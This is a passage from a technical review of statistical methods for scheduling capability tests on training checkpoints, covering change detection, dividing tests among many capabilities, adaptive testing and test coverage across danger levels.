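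Surprisingly, saving up the questions beats CUSUM for the larger jump. All 50 questions go to the newest checkpoint, so they all help detect a capability that emerged at any time in the past five days. With daily checks, the evaluator has to wait about five days after the change to collect that many relevant questions. For the smaller jump, even 50 questions are too few to show reliably in one check whether the capability has emerged, so adding up evidence across checks works better. Larger, less frequent checks also mean preparing fewer checkpoints, which can save considerable work if each one needs fine-tuning first.

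### Skipping tests while the evidence is weak

Both kinds of schedule use most of the evaluation budget before any change occurs. On-off observation reduces this spending by using the latest results to decide whether to test or skip the next checkpoint. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, had in mind cheap battery-powered sensors, such as those in a seabird habitat, that stay off most of the time and turn on more expensive equipment when they detect a change. A screening test that triggers a full evaluation has the same structure.

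Their method tracks the probability that the change has already happened. It raises the alarm when that probability exceeds a high threshold and skips observations when it falls below a low one. During a skip the probability rises, because the change is more likely to have happened as time passes, and the method resumes observing once the probability reaches the low threshold. In simulations, the method used up to 70 per cent fewer observations before the change while adding no more than 10 per cent to the detection delay.

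That version needs a prior estimate of how likely the change is at each step. A year later, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012) removed that requirement in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* by adapting CUSUM. Their method, DE-CuSum, lets W go below zero. While W is negative, the evaluator skips checkpoints, adding a fixed amount μ to W for each one skipped, and resumes testing when W gets back to zero.

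For the 50-question check tuned to a jump to 20 per cent, k successes change W by about 2.5k − 10.1. With μ set at 2.65, and W starting from zero, the rule becomes very simple:

| Successes out of 50 | Checkpoints to skip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 or more | None |

Before emergence, the evaluator tests roughly μ/(μ + D₀) of the checkpoints, where D₀ is the average fall in W per check. Here D₀ is about 7.6, so the evaluator tests about a quarter of them. If a capability emerges just after a score of zero, the next test is five days later. The evaluator can shorten this wait by limiting how far W can fall, which limits how many checkpoints in a row the rule can skip. Without such a limit, the worst-case delay has no upper bound.

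In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, each observation carried about 0.28 nats, close to the value of one question in the running example. Using half the observations added little delay, and using a quarter added a delay of about six observations. The added delay levelled off as they made false alarms rarer. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends the approach to jumps of unknown size.

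DE-CuSum clearly beat skipping observations at random, but an evaluator is more likely to test at regular intervals, which is harder to beat. With checks as large as 50 questions, the rule in the table is not very different from testing every fourth checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the next test comes sooner after a slightly suspicious result. Skipping is also less harmful for an evaluator than for a seabird researcher, because the skipped checkpoints are still in storage and can be tested later.

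### Testing more often as compute grows

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed scheduling tests by training compute alone, regardless of earlier results. After 10²² operations, the intervals between automatic tests would shorten exponentially, and training would stop automatically if a test showed a discontinuity. He argued that some capabilities emerge late in training, that downstream abilities can lag behind improvements in loss, and that the effect of a better algorithm is harder to predict than the effect of more compute. He thought developers were testing at steady intervals, or less often as training went on. The post contains no simulation or trial of the schedule.

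If the developer follows the schedule literally and makes each interval half the one before, the intervals add up to only twice the first. The tests bunch together near that point and never get past it, so the developer needs either a minimum interval or a known end to the run.

An evaluator who knows when the run will end can compare the schedule with equal spacing. Suppose the evaluator has 20 tests for a 100-day run and makes each interval 10 per cent shorter than the last. The intervals shrink from 11.4 days to 1.5.

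| When the capability emerges | Average delay, equal intervals | Average delay, shrinking intervals |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, equally likely | 2.5 days | 3.4 days |
| In the first 31 days | 2.5 days | 5.2 days |
| In the last 26 days | 2.5 days | 1.4 days |

Escalation is worthwhile only if late emergence is more likely or more harmful than early emergence. That is a reasonable assumption for dangerous capabilities, because early in a run the model is usually weaker than its predecessor, which evaluators have already tested. It reaches untested levels of capability only after it catches up. Hillebrandt wanted the extra tests to begin before the model approached the performance of the last frontier model. This is a better starting point than a fixed number of operations, which goes out of date as algorithms improve. He estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given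 level of performance every nine months. At that pace, about a twentieth as many operations in December 2026 would achieve what 10²² did in August 2023.

The automatic stop is harder to defend. With the mark at five successes out of 50, about six false alarms would each halt a very expensive run. Hillebrandt does propose correcting for the number of tests, but to keep the chance of any false alarm in 2,000 checks below 5 per cent, the evaluator would have to raise the mark to eight and would then miss a real jump to 20 per cent in about 19 per cent of checks. Even a statistically solid jump may only mean that the model has learned the answer format. A short pause for a second test with fresh questions would deal with most of these cases and cost far less.

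### Dating an emergence afterwards

After a run ends or an alarm sounds, the evaluator can test stored checkpoints to find when the capability emerged. Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search, which halves the range of possible dates with each test, so about 8 tests can replace 154. They tested the final checkpoint first and searched the earlier ones only if the model had the capability by then. They dated emergence to the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, which is at most 500 steps off when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

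The search can fail if the ability doesn't last. If it is present only from checkpoint 40 to checkpoint 70, for example, the test of the final checkpoint finds nothing and the search never starts. Noise can also make the search fail, because one wrong test result permanently sends it into the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues avoided this problem by checking which token the model ranked first, which doesn't vary between attempts. If a 50-question test misses the capability 1.9 per cent of the time, a search that uses eight tests could go wrong in this way up to 14 per cent of the time. Repeating the tests closest to the estimated date would catch many of these errors.

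Binary search gives no warning, because it starts from a checkpoint that already has the capability, but it can still help during a live run. If an alarm comes 16 checkpoints after the last negative result, four more tests will find the first checkpoint with the capability. The developer then knows which saved copies need protecting and how long staff have been using a model with that capability.

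Change-point analysis is another way to date an emergence, and it uses the whole series of results. Manna and colleagues trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. At every checkpoint, they measured how much more probable the model found the correct sentences than the incorrect ones. Then they looked for the point at which this gap shifted, using two methods:

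- a retrospective form of CUSUM, which tries every possible date and picks the one with the largest difference between the average gap before and after;
- the *ruptures* software library, which divides the series into stretches that are as uniform as possible.

The two methods often disagreed. For sentences with causative verbs, the first put the change at step 30,000 and the second at step 8,200. Across the nine contrasts that the model learned late, the average dates were about step 20,400 and step 7,000. One likely reason is that this form of CUSUM does not adjust for how many checkpoints lie on each side of a date. Averages over a few checkpoints are erratic, so the method tends to pick dates near the ends of the run, and many of its dates do fall there. An evaluator using one run's dates to schedule tests for the next should therefore try more than one method and be wary of dates on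 which they differ.

In 24 of the 67 contrasts, the model came to prefer the incorrect sentences early on and kept doing so. An evaluator who finds a change point therefore still has to check that the behaviour shifted towards the capability.

### What the standard theory assumes

The guarantees for CUSUM and its relatives hold under conditions that model testing meets only in part.

- **Independent results.** Each result should be a fresh draw. Evaluators often put the same questions to every checkpoint, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same ones right. If a model answers the same 5 of 50 questions each time, the CUSUM tuned to 20 per cent adds the same 2.4 at every check and raises the alarm by the sixth, although the model has not changed since the first. Drawing new questions from a large pool reduces the problem. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension of CUSUM to dependent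 results, but it requires a model of the dependence.
- **A known and constant baseline.** The evaluator has to know the success rate before emergence, and it has to stay put. Early checkpoints can supply an estimate, but a baseline that creeps upward during training will eventually set off the alarm.
- **An abrupt change.** The delay formula supposes that the success rate jumps from one value to the other. If it climbs steadily from 2 to 20 per cent over ten days, the CUSUM tuned to 20 per cent doesn't start to drift upward until the fourth day.
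- **A lasting change.** The standard theory gives the rule as long as it needs to reach the alarm level. If the capability may soon vanish, the probability of catching it in time matters more than the average delay, and Halme and Koivunen point to separate work on such transient changes.
- **A long series.** The delay formula is most accurate when false alarms are very rare, and a mean time to a false alarm is only a mean. With a γ of one million questions for each of 20 capabilities, and 5,000 questions on each, the chance of at least one false alarm somewhere could still be nearly one in ten.

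## Dividing tests among many capabilities

The schedules so far give each capability its own supply of tests. A developer who worries about 20 capabilities may be able to run only one test per checkpoint, so testing hacking at a checkpoint means not testing biology there. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection under a sampling constraint. Each capability's results over time form a stream. At each step the evaluator chooses which streams to test, often just one, and learns nothing about the rest. A policy therefore needs a rule for choosing the next test as well as a rule for raising the alarm. The aim is the shortest detection delay for a given mean time to a false alarm, γ.

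The problem dates from the 1960s, when the motivating example was a radar that could point in only one direction at a time. The evidence for today's policies comes from proofs, simulations and a few industrial and scientific datasets. None of the papers discussed below tested its policy on a model in training.

### How this differs from a bandit problem

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler tries to win as much as possible from several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide plays between exploring unfamiliar machines and playing the best one found so far. An evaluator dividing tests among capabilities faces a similar choice, so several detection policies borrow bandit algorithms.

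However, the gambler wants a large total reward, while the evaluator wants one prompt alarm, and a correct answer from the model is useful only as evidence. An evaluator who ran a bandit algorithm with correct answers as the reward would send most tests to whatever the model already does best, which may be an ability that emerged weeks ago. Halme and Koivunen point out that when the goal is a short delay, it isn't obvious what reward to assign to a single test, although a large log-likelihood ratio is a reasonable substitute.

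### Cycling through the capabilities

The simplest policy is a version of CUSUM with one running total, Y, that the evaluator carries from capability to capability:

1. Start with the first capability and Y = 0.
2. Test it and add the log-likelihood ratio of the result to Y.
3. If Y is zero or less, reset it to zero and move to the next capability.
4. If Y is positive but below the alarm level, test the same capability again at the next checkpoint.
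5. Raise the alarm when Y reaches log γ.

The evaluator moves on quickly from a capability that shows little sign of having emerged and keeps testing one that looks suspicious. As with a single capability, this alarm level keeps the mean time to a false alarm at γ or more, now counting false alarms across all the capabilities.

In *Optimum Multi-Stream Sequential Change-Point Detection with Sampling Control*, Xu, Mei and Moustakides studied the case where only one stream changes. They proved that as false alarms become rarer, the delay stays within a constant of the best possible delay for someone who sees every stream at every step. Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, extended the analysis to correlated streams and to changes in any number of them. Their optimality proof is weaker because it compares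 the policy only with others that face the same limit on testing. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how results are distributed before and after the change, and that every changed stream is equally easy to detect.

Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, simulated ten streams of which three changed, two of them half as much as the third. When the observer cycled through the streams, the detection delay depended heavily on which stream the observer was watching when the change came, because the observer can spend a long time gathering evidence of a weak change while a stronger one goes unwatched.

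### Twenty capabilities and one test a day

Suppose a run saves one checkpoint a day for 100 days, and the evaluator can give one ten-question test a day. There are 20 capabilities, and the success rate on each jumps from 2 to 20 per cent when that capability emerges. If the scores are tuned to that jump, a test with k successes changes the running total by about 2.5k − 2. With an alarm level of 9.2, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 days, so the chance of a false alarm during the run is roughly 1 per cent.

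Equal division tests each capability every 20 days and keeps a separate CUSUM for each. After a capability emerges, its CUSUM takes about four tests on average to reach the alarm level. The first test comes after ten days on average and the other three take 60 more, so the average delay is about 70 days. The run would end before most emergences were detected.

With cycling, a capability that hasn't emerged uses only about 1.25 tests per visit, because the model usually scores zero and the evaluator moves on. A full round lasts about 25 days, so the first test after emergence comes after 12.5 days on average. The next three tests usually follow on consecutive days. In about 16 per cent of visits after emergence, the evaluator moves on by bad luck before the alarm, and waiting for another round adds about four days to the average. The average detection delay is therefore about 20 days.

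| Daily test | Equal division | Cycling | If the evaluator knew which capability to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 70 days | 20 days | 3.5 days |
| 50 questions | 14 days | 11 days | 0.7 days |

One 50-question test is usually enough to tell whether a capability has jumped, so retesting a suspicious one gains little. However, each of these tests uses five times as much of the testing budget as a short one. Running one every fifth day worked well for detecting a large jump in a single capability, but it works badly here because a full round would take 100 days. With many capabilities, it is better to give each a short first test and immediately follow up on any suspicious result.

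An evaluator has one advantage over a sensor operator because follow-up tests don't have to wait for new checkpoints. Running them all on the same day, if the budget allows, shortens the 20-day delay by about three days. Most of the remaining delay comes from finding the right capability. Cutting the list from 20 capabilities to ten would reduce the average delay to about 11 days, so every doubtful addition slows the detection of everything else on the list.

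### Testing whatever looks most suspicious

In cycling, the evaluator discards a capability's results when moving on to another. Another approach keeps a running total for every stream and always tests the streams with the highest totals, but the evaluator can get stuck on a few of them. Top-r based adaptive sampling (TRAS), an industrial monitoring method from 2015, deals with this by adding a small constant Δ to the total of every untested stream at each step, so that the evaluator eventually tests neglected streams. It raises an alarm when the sum of the r highest totals exceeds a set level. According to Halme and Koivunen, a small positive Δ works better in practice than none, but the analysis is difficult and there is no simple way to find the best value.

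Thompson sampling, a bandit method, chooses partly at random according to how likely each option is to be the best. Zhang and Mei (2020), in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control*, adapted it to change detection with the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R:

- If the evaluator tests a stream, R becomes (R + 1) times the likelihood ratio of the result.
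- If the evaluator skips it, R becomes R + 1.
- Before each round, the evaluator adds a random amount to every R and tests the streams with the highest sums. The amount is a random draw multiplied by the likelihood ratio of all the stream's results so far, so it shrinks for streams with many unremarkable results.
- The alarm sounds when the highest values of R, without the random amounts, add up to more than a level A.

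For K independent streams, the mean time to a false alarm is at least A/K. Zhang and Mei also proved that every stream still has a chance of being tested as long as nothing has changed, and that an observer who reaches a changed stream may stay on it permanently. They left a bound on the delay as an open problem.

The simulations had 100 streams, and the observer could watch ten at a time. The change came at the first step, and the mean time to a false alarm was 1,000 steps.

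| Policy | Average delay, one stream changed | Average delay, ten streams changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, favouring the right streams | 12 | 6 |
| Thompson sampling, favouring none | 19 | 8 |
| The same statistic without the random amounts | 19 | 8 |
| TRAS, Δ = 0.03 | 36 | 12 |
| TRAS, Δ = 0.1 | 63 | 23 |

The random draws made almost no difference here, so most of the advantage over TRAS must have come from the statistic itself, including the way it raises the scores of untested streams. The draws did help when the jump was larger than the observer had assumed, cutting the delay for a single changed stream from 13 steps to 9. The poor result for TRAS at Δ = 0.1 shows how much a badly chosen constant can hurt performance, and an evaluator with a single training run has little chance to tune one.

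### Exploring at random

A simpler way to avoid getting stuck is to run some tests on streams chosen at random. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) describes an observer that tests a random stream with a fixed probability ε. The rest of the time, the observer runs whichever test would be most informative if its current best guess about the change were right. It bases that guess on the random tests and uses the other tests as evidence for raising the alarm.

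In simulations with 20 streams, one test per step and ε = 0.2, the adaptive policy took an average of 196 steps to detect the change. Choosing every test at random took 616 steps, while an observer who already knew which stream would change took 31. Increasing the number of streams from 10 to 25 raised the adaptive policy's delay from 112 steps to 253 but left the informed observer's at about 30. Gopalan and colleagues also tested the policy on recordings of four factory machines, one of which developed a fault. The adaptive policy did nearly as well as the informed observer there, though it had only four machines to search.

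Veeravalli and colleagues calculated that the delay guarantee is loose, with an upper bound more than 160 times the matching lower bound. They also objected that exploring at a fixed rate forever wastes tests once the evidence clearly points to one stream. Their policy explores only at a few scheduled times. It uses a window of recent results to estimate which streams have changed, so that results from before the change don't distort the estimate. They proved that the policy is first-order optimal (a term explained below) for any change on a finite list drawn up in advance, including changes of unequal size. The policy beat cycling in their ten-stream simulation, but its window has to grow as the observer demands fewer false alarms.

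Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, reduce exploration gradually instead. For each of M streams, the observer keeps a generalised likelihood ratio, so there is no need to list possible jumps or choose a smallest one. The observer also estimates the time ν̂ at which the most suspicious stream changed. At time t, the next test goes to a random stream with probability

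min(1, M / (t − ν̂)^(1/3))

and otherwise to the most suspicious stream. The proof requires independent streams with the same known distribution before the change, and exactly one stream that changes. It shows approximate first-order optimality for a change at the start of monitoring, which the authors use as a stand-in for the worst case.

The formula reduces the probability of a random choice too slowly for model testing. With 20 capabilities, that probability stays at 1 until 8,000 steps after the estimated change, because the cube root of 8,000 is 20. On a run with 100 checkpoints and one test at each, the evaluator would choose every test at random. A developer could use a faster decay, but the proof would no longer apply as it stands.

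### What first-order optimality leaves out

A policy is first-order optimal if the ratio of its delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as γ goes to infinity. The shortest possible delay is roughly log(γ)/D, where D is now the information in one test of the changed stream. The number of streams doesn't appear in this formula because finding the changed stream takes a roughly fixed time, while the time needed to collect evidence grows with γ. The search therefore becomes a negligible share of the total delay as γ grows.

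At practical false-alarm rates, searching for the capability that emerged accounts for most of the detection delay. In the 20-capability example, each ten-question test after emergence provides about 3 nats of evidence, so the formula gives a delay of 9.2/3, or about 3 days, while cycling through all the capabilities takes 20 days. The formula would come within 10 per cent of the true delay only if the mean time to a false alarm exceeded 10²⁰⁰ days.

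Chaudhuri and colleagues provide a bound that makes the search cost explicit. When one stream has changed, the main search term is

(unchanged streams × average tests spent on each per visit) / (chance that a visit to the changed stream ends in an alarm)

In the example this is 19 × 1.25 / 0.84, or about 28 days, which is the wait if the capability emerges just after the evaluator has moved on from it. The stronger, second-order result of Xu and colleagues doesn't remove this wait either, because it only keeps the extra delay below some constant, and a constant of 28 days is a large part of a 100-day run.

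Simulations by Kartzman and colleagues show that the delay can approach its theoretical minimum slowly as the alarm level rises. With ten streams and normally distributed results, the delay was three times the minimum at an alarm level of 1,000 and still 1.7 times the minimum at 10,000. The alarm level is roughly the logarithm of γ, so a level of 10,000 corresponds to a mean time to a false alarm with more than 4,000 digits. An evaluator choosing between policies should therefore simulate them with realistic numbers of capabilities and checkpoints, and treat first-order optimality as a minimum requirement.

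### Capabilities that emerge together

If related capabilities emerge together, as they did in Lubana and colleagues' small language model, their emergence is easier to detect because the evaluator only has to test one of them.

When several capabilities emerge together, the order of the cycle affects how soon the evaluator tests one of them. Suppose four of the 20 capabilities emerge together. If they are evenly spaced in the cycle, the evaluator tests one of them after about 3 days on average. If they are next to each other, the average wait is about 9 days, compared with 12.5 for a capability that emerges alone. Spreading related capabilities through the cycle is therefore better than testing all the biology in one week and all the hacking in the next.

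An evaluator can also mix related capabilities in one test. If all five capabilities in a test emerge together, two questions on each detect the change as well as ten questions on one. But if only one of the five emerges, the overall success rate rises only from 2 to 5.6 per cent, and each question provides about a thirteenth as much information as when all five emerge. Scoring each capability separately recovers some of the lost information.

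When test scores for unrelated capabilities rise at the same time, the model may only have learned the answer format, so the evaluator should check for that before raising an alarm for each capability.

Most of the policies above stop at the first alarm, but a developer still has 19 other capabilities to monitor. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (2019) deals with streams that each change at their own time. Its rule keeps as many streams in use as possible while limiting the share of them that have already changed. This share is important for safety because it corresponds to the share of capabilities listed as "not yet" that have in fact emerged. Halme and Koivunen describe methods for limiting the share of alarms that are false. If the evaluator has sound prior probabilities for when each capability will emerge, it is enough to raise each alarm when the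 probability that the capability has emerged reaches a fixed level, the same for all capabilities. At a level of 90 per cent, no more than about one alarm in ten should be false.

### Weighting by harm and cost

So far every capability has counted equally and every test has cost the same. Veeravalli and colleagues assume equal costs too, and name unequal ones as a subject for further work. For a fixed schedule, however, the square-root rule for spacing the tests of one capability extends easily to many. As before, h is the daily chance of emergence, k the harm from each day's delay and c the cost of a test. If one test is enough to detect an emergence, the expected harm is lowest when the evaluator tests each capability with a frequency proportional to

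√(hk / c)

A capability that does four times as much harm per day as another should get twice as many tests. If its tests also cost four times as much, the two should get the same number.

Making the number of tests directly proportional to the harm gains nothing. Suppose four of the 20 capabilities cause nine times as much harm per day as the other 16, and all 20 are equally likely to emerge and take equal effort to test.

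| Division of one test a day | Interval for the four | Interval for the other 16 | Average delay, weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Square root of harm | 9.3 days | 28 days | 7.5 days |
| Proportional to harm | 5.8 days | 52 days | 10 days |

Proportional division always gives the same weighted delay as equal division, because the longer waits for the less harmful capabilities exactly cancel the shorter waits for the more harmful ones.

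An evaluator can also use weights to set the alarm level. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM in which the evaluator gives each possible change a prior probability p and sets its alarm level at b − log p. A capability that is ten times as likely to emerge then needs 2.3 nats less evidence to trigger an alarm, or about one fewer success in the ten-question example. An evaluator could lower the level for a very harmful capability in the same way, but this would cause more false alarms for that capability.

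For policies that respond to results, a natural rule is to test the capability with the highest value of

(probability that it has emerged × harm per day of delay) / cost of the test

None of the guarantees above covers this rule. The closest evidence is the simulation by Zhang and Mei in which favouring the right streams cut the delay from 19 steps to 12. But the favoured streams always included at least some of those that changed, so the simulation doesn't show how much longer detection takes when the evaluator favours the wrong capabilities.

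## Choosing test difficulty: at the model's current level or beyond it

After choosing a capability to test, the evaluator must decide how hard the questions should be. Questions at the model's current level measure steady progress well, but a model that suddenly improves may answer nearly all of them correctly, and the evaluator won't know how much it has improved. Much harder questions would show how much, but the evaluator learns very little from them while the model fails them all. Adaptive testing, a method from educational exams, concentrates on questions at the current level. A mathematical model by three researchers at Teesside University shows what can go wrong when tests cover only some levels of danger.

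### How adaptive testing works

Adaptive tests rest on item response theory, which places test-takers and questions on a single scale. Each language model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply success rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This gives an S-shaped curve of success against ability, which passes through 50 per cent where ability equals difficulty. The examples below set a to 1.

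An answer is informative if the evaluator couldn't have predicted it. The Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the model's ability, is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

This is largest when P is 50 per cent. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so badly matched questions are expensive:

| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of success | Information per question | Questions for a standard error of 0.3 |
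|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 44 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.018 | 630 |

An adaptive test works as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the answers of many earlier models. This step is called calibration.
2. Start the new model on a question of middling difficulty.
3. Re-estimate the model's ability after each answer.
4. Ask the unused question that has the most information at that estimate.
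5. Stop after a fixed number of questions, or when the standard error is small enough.

### Savings on real checkpoints

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to pretraining. They calibrated six public benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's score between successive checkpoints and divided the total by the score's net change over the run. A score that only rises gets about 1, however abruptly it does so, so the measure doesn't count a real jump as noise.

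| Questions per benchmark | Noise, random questions | Noise, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions gave results about as steady as 500 random ones. With ten questions, slightly more than half of the improvement came from scoring answers on the ability scale, which alone cut the noise from 29.0 to 18.2. With 50 or more, most of the improvement came from choosing the questions adaptively, since 100 random questions scored on the ability scale still had a noise of 17.8. The ability scale also remained useful for longer. On one benchmark, a model's accuracy levelled off in the last 30 per cent of training while its estimated ability kept rising. The number of questions needed for a given precision varied from about 20 early in one run to more than 80 midway, so a fixed number would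 have been too large at some checkpoints and too small at others.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar savings on finished models. On a benchmark of 5,600 questions, 41 adaptively chosen questions gave an average error of 0.157 in estimated ability, compared with 0.240 for 100 random ones.

The advantage was smaller for a system already in use. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent over 52 days. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. With 50 questions, adaptive testing on a single ability scale estimated the full score with an average error of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for random sampling. The two methods were equally accurate at 100 questions. Adaptive testing with several ability scales was more accurate at every test size, with an error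 of 2.0 points at 100 questions.

None of these three studies measured detection delay. They show that adaptive tests can estimate a score with less testing, which should help with detection. However, She and Lin note that their error measures don't count missed regressions or false alarms.

### When the model jumps

An evaluator who tests every checkpoint might try to save more questions by starting each test from the previous ability estimate. This works while progress is slow. Suppose the last estimate was 0 and the evaluator expects the new ability to be within about 0.3 of it (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3), but the model has jumped to 4. Its success rate on questions of difficulty 4 has then risen from 2 to 50 per cent.

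The evaluator's expectation now outweighs the evidence, so five correct answers in a row raise the estimate only to about 0.2. After 50 questions it reaches about 1.4, which implies a success rate of 7 per cent on the hard questions, when the true rate is 50 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.3, the same five correct answers would have raised the estimate to about 3.5.

A stopping rule can make this worse. If the evaluator counts the narrow expectation as evidence, the standard error is already 0.3 before the first question, so a rule that ends the test when the standard error reaches 0.3 would end it almost at once.

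Published methods mostly avoid the problem by starting each test afresh. Hofmann and colleagues begin with the same question at every checkpoint, and *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes a test that gives every model the same ten questions before adapting. This adds only a few questions.

An evaluator who still wants to start from the last estimate can discard it and restart with much harder questions if the model answers the first ten questions correctly. A model should answer about half the questions in an adaptive test correctly, so ten correct answers at the start have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if the old estimate is right, but about 80 per cent after the jump in the example. In 2,000 tests, this rule would cause about two unnecessary restarts.

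Restarting helps only if the question bank has hard enough questions. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. The ability estimate for a model that jumps beyond that point is therefore coarse. Calibration also gets less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split.

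Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, extend the question bank when a model falls outside the range it covers. Their search combines simple requests with added constraints until it finds questions that the new model passes about half the time. Nine reference models then answer these questions so that the questions can be placed on the existing scale. This could help after a jump in capability, but if all nine fail a question, their answers reveal little about how hard it is.

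Many dangerous capabilities have no calibrated bank of test items to extend. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) raises this objection to using adaptive selection for new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks.

### Harder questions detect jumps faster

The best question for detecting a jump may differ from the best one for measuring ability. Detection speed depends on D, the average evidence per question after the change. The table gives D for a model that starts with an ability of 0 and either jumps by 4 or improves by 0.5.

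| Question difficulty | Success before the change | Success after a jump of 4 | D for a jump of 4, nats | D for a gain of 0.5, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 1.52 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 50% | 1.33 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 0.35 | 0.0004 |

Questions at the model's current level are best for tracking a small gain. For detecting the large jump, questions 2 or 4 units harder provide more than twice as much evidence, because the model almost never answered them correctly before. Questions 6 units harder are too difficult even after the jump.

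An evaluator can therefore set most questions at the model's current level and include a small number of hard ones in every check. With twelve questions of difficulty 4, a jump of 4 produces about 16 nats on average, more than the 13.8 needed for an alarm in the earlier CUSUM example. The alarm would sound at the first check about 60 per cent of the time and by the second about 97 per cent. The hard questions should cover several levels of difficulty, because a jump of 2 produces 0.13 nats on a question of difficulty 4 but 0.43 on one of difficulty 2.

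The hard questions shouldn't be multiple choice. If a model can guess the answer with a probability of c, its success rate becomes

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four answer options, c is about 0.25, and D for a question of difficulty 4 falls from 1.33 to 0.29, because a correct answer is much weaker evidence when the model was already getting a quarter of such questions right by guessing.

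Some ways of saving money remove these hard questions. She and Lin tested a method that skips any question with a stable record over the past week and reuses its old result. If a model had always failed the hard questions, this method would keep recording failures after the model learned to answer them. The developers of the data-analysis agent instead chose a fixed set of questions covering the full range of difficulty, mainly because it was simpler to run. It was less accurate than the best adaptive method, but every check included hard questions, and developers could compare results on the same questions across runs.

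### A model of tests at different levels of danger

The calculations above start from the model's ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, start from the danger that each test is meant to detect. Their model has these assumptions:

- Danger has a single scale, y, and every test has a place on it.
- A test sensitivity function, r(y), gives the rate at which tests detect danger at level y. It is high where the developer has many good tests and low where there are few.
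- The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects danger.
- Tests above the model's true level, yₜ, never give a positive result, so there are no false positives.

To find the distribution of the estimate, divide the scale between ŷ and the true level into thin slices. Tests in a slice of width du detect danger with probability r(u)du. The estimate is no higher than ŷ only if every slice above ŷ fails to detect anything. Multiplying the chances of failure gives

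F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

Bova and colleagues use this to measure how well a set of tests performs:

- The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. The paper calls it positive, but the formula makes it negative, because without false positives the estimate can't exceed the true level. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate ends up about 1/k too low.
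- The miss probability is the chance that no test ever detects the model crossing a danger threshold, y*. It equals exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to the maximum level.
- The lag is the average time between the crossing and its detection, counting only the crossings that a test detects.

In the paper's worked example, the threshold is 5, the maximum is 10, and the model's danger rises by 1 at each time step. The paper compares a strong and a weak set of tests. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. The paper then assumes that the developer hasn't built enough tests for high levels, so both sensitivities drop to 0.1 above level 6. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, gives the average wait if a missed crossing counts as the full five steps.

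| Sensitivity | Miss probability | Lag if detected | Average wait including misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Below 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 | 2.8 |

With even coverage, the weak tests still detect the crossing 92 per cent of the time, because they have five levels in which to do so. When their sensitivity drops above level 6, they have only one good level left and miss the crossing about 41 per cent of the time.

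The tests' average detection lag gets shorter when the tests get worse, because they now miss many crossings they would have detected late, and missed crossings don't count towards the average. An evaluator who reports only the lag could mistake this for an improvement, so the miss probability should always appear beside it.

A poorly placed threshold has a similar effect. Bova and colleagues find that raising the threshold into the range with few tests can push the miss probability above 80 per cent for both sets. If the threshold lies in a gap with no tests, detection can't begin until the model is past the gap.

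### Why testing at only one level fails

Putting every test near the estimated current level of danger would be the best plan if the estimate were right and the developer could forecast the next level. But the estimate tends to be too low, which makes the next tests too easy, and the errors can build up. A sudden change in the trend makes this worse, because the forecast depends on past estimates.

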